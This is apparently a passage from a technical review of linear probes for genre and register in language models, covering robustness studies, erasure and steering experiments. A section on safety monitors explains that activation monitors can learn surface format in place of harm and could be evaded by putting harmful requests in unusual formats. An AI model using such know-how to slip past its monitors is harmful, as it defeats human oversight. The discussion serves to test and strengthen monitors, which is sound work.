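Register can interfere with a probe even when it gives the probe no shortcut to the right answer. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, studied probes that predict whether an answer to a medical question is correct. They paired each of 500 exam questions with one right and one wrong answer, then had a language model rewrite every pair in four registers: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, a clinician's shorthand notes and casual internet talk.

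Every question appears in every register with both a right and a wrong answer, so register alone cannot predict the label. The researchers kept all versions of a question on the same side of the split. They trained the probes on textbook prose, using the last token of the question, in four models with two to eight billion parameters.

| Change from training to test | Average drop in AUROC |
|---|---|
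| New medical specialties | 0.03 |
| New registers | 0.095 |
| Medical questions from MMLU | 0.12 |
| Questions from MedMCQA, another exam collection | 0.21 |

Mishra and colleagues call the probes largely robust to register, which is generous. The average AUROC on textbook prose was only 0.775, so a drop of 0.095 removes about a third of the margin over chance, and a drop of 0.21 removes about three quarters. Clinical shorthand was the hardest register for all four models. Training on a mixture of the four registers recovered an average of 0.061 on the three registers that were new to the original probe.

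The failure on MedMCQA is harder to explain. The researchers had 100 of its questions rewritten in the style of the training questions, with the answers unchanged, and AUROC stayed at 0.56, so format is not the cause. Specialty and register together do not account for such a large drop either. The researchers suspect the cause is how each exam's writers construct wrong answers, but they reached this by elimination and did not test it.

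On 84 online forum questions written by real patients, the probes on the two largest models scored 0.695 and 0.680, about as well as on the artificial patient language. The probes on the two smaller models scored 0.606 and 0.542.

### Consequences for monitors

A monitor that scores activations for signs of danger needs training examples of dangerous and harmless text, and the two often come from different sources. Noël found that word counts separate the harmful and harmless instructions in a widely used dataset with an AUROC of 0.993, as in the test-detection data, and that length alone gives 0.799. A high score on such data therefore doesn't show that a monitor has learned anything about harm.

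A shortcut can work well as long as form and danger go together. Someone trying to evade the monitor has a reason to separate them, for instance by putting a harmful request into an unusual format. Devbunova's first probe missed all the free-form tests, which suggests how badly a monitor could fail in that case. Before relying on a monitor, its developers should test it on harmful and harmless content in each of several formats, using sources not used in training. Nayan and colleagues recommend similar checks for safety evaluations, including paired prompts with the same meaning and varied templates.

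Alarm thresholds also need checking, because in the medical study the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across registers for one model. A monitor with a single threshold could then raise no alarms on one kind of text and constant alarms on another, even if it ranked the examples within each kind correctly.

An overall false-alarm rate can hide a much higher rate in one genre. In an invented example, code makes up 10% of harmless traffic, and a monitor wrongly flags 8% of the code and 0.2% of everything else. The overall rate is only about 1%, but code is 40 times as likely to trigger a false alarm as other harmless traffic. Reporting the rate separately for each genre would reveal the problem, and a simple text-based classifier would be enough to sort the traffic by genre.

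## Whether the model uses the genre information a probe finds

A probe can find genre information that the model never uses to predict the next token. Two studies from 2020 tested whether this happens with grammatical properties, and more recent work covers literary style, authorship and informal language, which are closer to genre.

### Readable but unneeded

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. For one network, they kept only sentence pairs with both main verbs in the past tense, so representing tense could not help it do the task. They trained a second network on the same number of ordinary pairs, then probed both for tense on new sentences. They repeated this with two other properties, whether the subject was singular or plural and whether the object was.

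| Property | Probe accuracy, property varied in training | Probe accuracy, property constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

These figures are for a recurrent network with averaged states, and chance accuracy is 50%. Much of the accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%.

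A researcher could run a similar test for genre by training a language model only on stories, so that genre is constant, and then probing it on texts of several genres. Parra's small models trained on children's stories could be used for this. If the probe were nearly as accurate as one trained on a model that had seen every genre, its accuracy would not be evidence that a model uses genre information.

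In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed a property from BERT's final states and measured whether BERT got worse at predicting words. They trained a linear probe, removed the directions it used, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until a probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

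| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Before any information was removed, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly. Accuracy was this high because the input included the word BERT had to predict. Removing part of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing phrase boundaries did not lower it, although probes could find them easily. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one point. BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them by the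 last one.

Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation (0.085) with a property's importance for word prediction. But six is a small sample, and the number of dimensions removed varied greatly between properties. Erasing the grammatical links between words required removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing as many random directions harmed word prediction nearly as much.

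### Why removing one direction is not enough

A common shortcut is to remove only the direction that the probe found and see whether the model gets worse. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found that this leaves the genre information in place. Suppose a state consists of two numbers that are both 1 for recipes and 0 for stories. A probe that uses only the first number stops working once that number is set to zero, but a new probe can use the second. If the model also relied on the first number, its predictions get worse even though genre is still available. If it relied only on the second, its predictions stay the same, even if it depends on genre completely.

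Jiang trained small networks on tasks such as tracking whether a string has contained an odd number of 1s so far. After Jiang removed one direction, a newly trained probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 networks.

On two of the three tasks, removing one direction lowered the networks' own accuracy by at most 5%, so the networks did not seem to depend on the information. Jiang then repeated the removal until probes failed or 100 of the 128 dimensions had been removed. For nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, this reduced the networks' margin over chance by 78% to 98%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 4%.

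In the one exception, a new probe was at chance after 23 removals but the network still solved the task, so it did not depend on a linearly readable version of the answer at that layer.

These tasks are much simpler than predicting text, and the method removes only what a linear probe can find. Erasure was also often incomplete in the larger pretrained models Jiang tested, so their results are lower bounds.

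The layer where a probe works best may also be the wrong place to intervene. In a pretrained model with 160 million parameters, a probe for how deeply brackets were nested worked best at layer 11, but removing the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7.

### Literary genre and word order

An experimenter can also change the text and see whether the model's answer changes. In *Looking for the inner music*, Hicke and Mimno (2025) retrained language models to name the author or genre of single sentences from novels, each 20 to 50 words long. The genres were fantasy, historical fiction, horror, mystery and science fiction, which are bookshop categories rather than registers. On novels absent from training, the two best models, Flan-T5 XL and Llama-3 8B, named the genre correctly about half the time, roughly 2.5 times the chance rate. This figure rests on only five novels, one per genre.

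Shuffling the words of each sentence lowered Flan-T5's accuracy at identifying both authors and genres below that of a linear classifier on word frequencies. Shuffling does not affect the word-frequency classifier, so the shuffled sentences still contained enough information for higher accuracy than Flan-T5 achieved. Flan-T5 evidently relied on word order and did not use all the evidence in the words themselves. Part of the drop may have occurred because the model's training for the task included no shuffled sentences.

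Pronouns mattered more for Flan-T5 than any other class of common words, which fits Biber and Conrad's account of how registers differ. They had no special importance for Llama-3, perhaps because it recognised many of the books. Before any retraining, it could name the author of 42% of the sentences in the genre test, while Flan-T5 could name almost none. Hicke and Mimno found that masking common words lowered accuracy less than masking the same number of words at random. The difference was slight for Flan-T5 and about 8 points for Llama-3. Removing punctuation and capital letters made the models slightly worse at identifying authors but barely affected how well they identified genre.

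Without retraining, Flan-T5 picked the right genre 44% of the time from a list of five. It can therefore use genre information to answer a question about genre, but it may not use it when continuing a story.

### Authorship models with the same readable features

Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, compared four models that search for passages by the same author. Three started from the same pretrained network and had the same training data, but compared passages in different ways. One averaged the tokens of each passage and compared the averages. The other two used late interaction, which matches each token, or each pair of neighbouring tokens, with the most similar one in the other passage and adds up the similarities. The fourth was a standard search model with no training on authorship.

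The researchers probed averaged states for simple style features, such as word length and punctuation. For each model, the table gives the share of variation in average word length that the best probe explained (R²) and the share of correct passages among the top 20 search results.

| Model | R² for word length | Correct passages found in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.575 | 12.1% |
| Late interaction, single tokens | 0.580 | 48.5% |
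| Late interaction, pairs of tokens | 0.579 | 49.7% |
| No training on authorship | 0.576 | 16.7% |

The probe results barely reflect the fourfold difference in performance. Probes could also read other features, such as the frequencies of "we" and "the", about equally well from all four models. But these are crude measures of style, and the models may differ in subtler features that nobody probed.

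Kulumba and colleagues also tried to find the layer where each model combines its evidence about authorship. They ran a model on a passage by different authors and replaced its states at one layer with those from a passage by the right authors. The model with averaging then ranked the passages correctly from about layer 10, and the late-interaction models from layers 15 and 16. These numbers are hard to interpret. If the replacement covered every token, the later layers would get the same input as for the right passage, and a late-interaction model would produce the same score whichever layer the researchers chose. The replacement must have been narrower than the description suggests.

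### Steering towards informal language

Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, changed a model's register by altering its activations. They collected sentences in English, Hebrew and Russian that use the same word either literally or as slang, such as "fire" for a blaze or for something excellent. They used a sparse autoencoder to break Gemma-2-9B-IT's activations at that word into components, then listed the 100 components for each language whose activity was most associated with slang.

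At layer 20, ten components were on all three lists. When the researchers shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the average overlap was 0.74 and the highest was 7.

They then averaged the directions of these ten components and added multiples of this average to the model's states while it completed sentences such as "I think that". Another language model rated the completions from 0 (very informal) to 1 (very formal). In six languages not used to find the components, the average rating was 0.55 with the strongest push towards formality and 0.25 with the strongest push towards informality.

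As a control, Kialy and colleagues steered with sets of ten random components. In English, ratings stayed between 0.42 and 0.44, while the slang components moved them from 0.62 to 0.17. This comparison used a stronger push than the main experiment, which made the slang-steered text less coherent. The control can't rule out that the judge mistook broken text for informal text, although the researchers argue that it does, because they report that the randomly steered text remained coherent. The main results are more convincing on this point because they come from steering strengths at which the text stayed fluent.

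About half of the ten components directly favour words like "dudes" and "vibes", so part of the effect may be a push towards slang vocabulary. But a push towards English slang words would not explain why the Russian completions contained Russian slang. The direction may also combine informality with enthusiasm, because slang uses of words like "fire" often express approval.

Steering shows that adding this direction changes the model's output. Testing whether the model normally relies on it would require removing the components while the model continues an informal text. The components also come from single words in context, so the experiment doesn't show what a passage average would contain.

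### A difference in wording that probes missed

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, had GPT-4 rewrite requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles, one that earlier research associates with women and one that it associates with men. The women-associated style had more hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives and uses of "we". GPT-4's answers to requests in that style were less formal, with an average formality score of 60.2 for emails, compared with 63.1 for the men-associated style.

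The style of a request did not always carry over to the answer. Polite expressions were 7 to 60 times as common in the women-associated requests, but the answers did not differ significantly in politeness.

The researchers trained linear probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to tell the two styles apart, using what they describe as mean-pooled activations. Accuracy was about 0.50, or chance, at layer 0, where the states are still word vectors. It rose to 0.962 at layer 1 and peaked at 0.988 at layer 5.

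The result at layer 0 is very surprising because a linear probe on averaged word vectors is a bag-of-words classifier, and these requests use different words. Email requests averaged 9.0 hedges in one style and 3.3 in the other. Two limitations of such a probe don't explain the result. It misses differences in word order, and it can miss an inconsistent difference, for instance if hedges mark one style in half the requests and the other style in the rest.

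How the researchers extracted the activations may explain the result. They may have used the activation of one fixed token, such as the marker that opens the assistant's turn, instead of the average. At layer 0, that token has the same vector in every request, so any probe would perform at chance. The first attention layer then adds information from earlier words, which would make accuracy jump.

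A second result fits this explanation. Each request also told the model to sign off with a particular name, and a probe for whether the name was a man's or a woman's was at chance at layer 0 too, although averaged word vectors should have revealed the names. The explanation is still only an inference, because Van Koevering and Field call the probes mean-pooled and their technical appendix does not describe the pooling. Retraining the probe on newly averaged word vectors would be an easy check. If the explanation is right, the jump shows attention moving word information to one position and is not evidence that style becomes readable only after a layer of processing.

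Their interventions are also hard to interpret. Replacing activations for one style with those for the other changed the model's next-token predictions most when done in the early layers. Replacing all the activations at layer 0 would be the same as swapping the requests, and differently worded requests usually lead to different predictions whatever their style. Swaps between two requests in the same style would show how much of the change is due to style. Adding the women-associated direction made the model's answers more hesitant, but subtracting the same amount produced formatting errors and stray place names. The researchers report no comparison with random directions.

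### How to test a genre probe by intervention

None of these studies intervenes on a mean-pooled genre probe, but together they suggest how to do it. The model never computes a passage's average, so the experimenter has to change the states of the tokens. Let u be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and let m be the average state over many passages. To remove the direction, the experimenter replaces each state h with

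h − [(h − m) · u] u

and to add it, with

h + αu

where α sets the strength. The passage average changes in the same way. After removal, it has the same component along u for every passage, so the original probe can no longer use that direction.

If a probe was trained on standardised averages, as in the Mistral-7B experiment, its weight for each dimension must be divided by that dimension's standard deviation before the probe's direction is removed from the activations. If two dimensions have equal weights but standard deviations of 2 and 0.01, the second then counts 200 times as much as the first. The direction may end up pointing almost entirely along a dimension that hardly varies, so that removing it changes almost nothing. Jiang found such a case, in which removing the probe's direction lowered accuracy by 0.02%, while removing 256 directions eliminated most of the model's accuracy.

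To test removal, the experimenter can measure how well the model predicts the real continuations of texts in each genre. To test addition, the experimenter can give the model openings that could lead to several genres, such as "The kitchen was still warm", and have people label the genre of what it writes next. The probe can't be used for this labeling, because adding u raises its score automatically. The labelers should also record the subject of each continuation, in case adding u changes the subject, say from magic to computing, but not the genre.

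Random directions provide the baseline for both tests. For addition, they should have the same length as the genre direction. For removal, they should match the genre directions in number and carry a similar amount of variance. The ranking test for random networks also works here, with random directions in place of the networks.

If removing one direction has no effect, the experimenter can keep removing directions, as Elazar and colleagues did, until new probes fail to predict the genre. This could take many directions, because genre affects the frequencies of hundreds of words. The experimenter also needs to train new probes at later layers, which may recompute the genre from the words.

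| New probe after removal | Model's predictions | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Still accurate | No worse than after random removal | Nothing about whether the model needs genre |
| Still accurate | Worse than after random removal | The model depends on the removed directions, but genre is still available |
| At chance | No worse than after random removal | The model does not need linearly readable genre at that layer |
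| At chance | Worse than after random removal | The model needs genre or something removed along with it |

The last result is ambiguous because erasing genre information also erases information about words. Afterward, a model might predict code badly only because it has lost information about which earlier tokens were semicolons.

Elazar and colleagues controlled for this problem. After erasing part of speech, they gave BERT the correct tags as extra input and retrained the step that predicts words. Accuracy rose from 62% to 97%, so the missing tags could account for the damage. When they did the same for grammatical links, accuracy reached only 74%, so the removal had taken other information too. In a genre experiment, the extra input would be one vector for each genre. If the vector for "code" restored most of the model's accuracy on programs, the loss of genre could explain the damage.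 If it restored little, the removal had probably erased information about the individual words.
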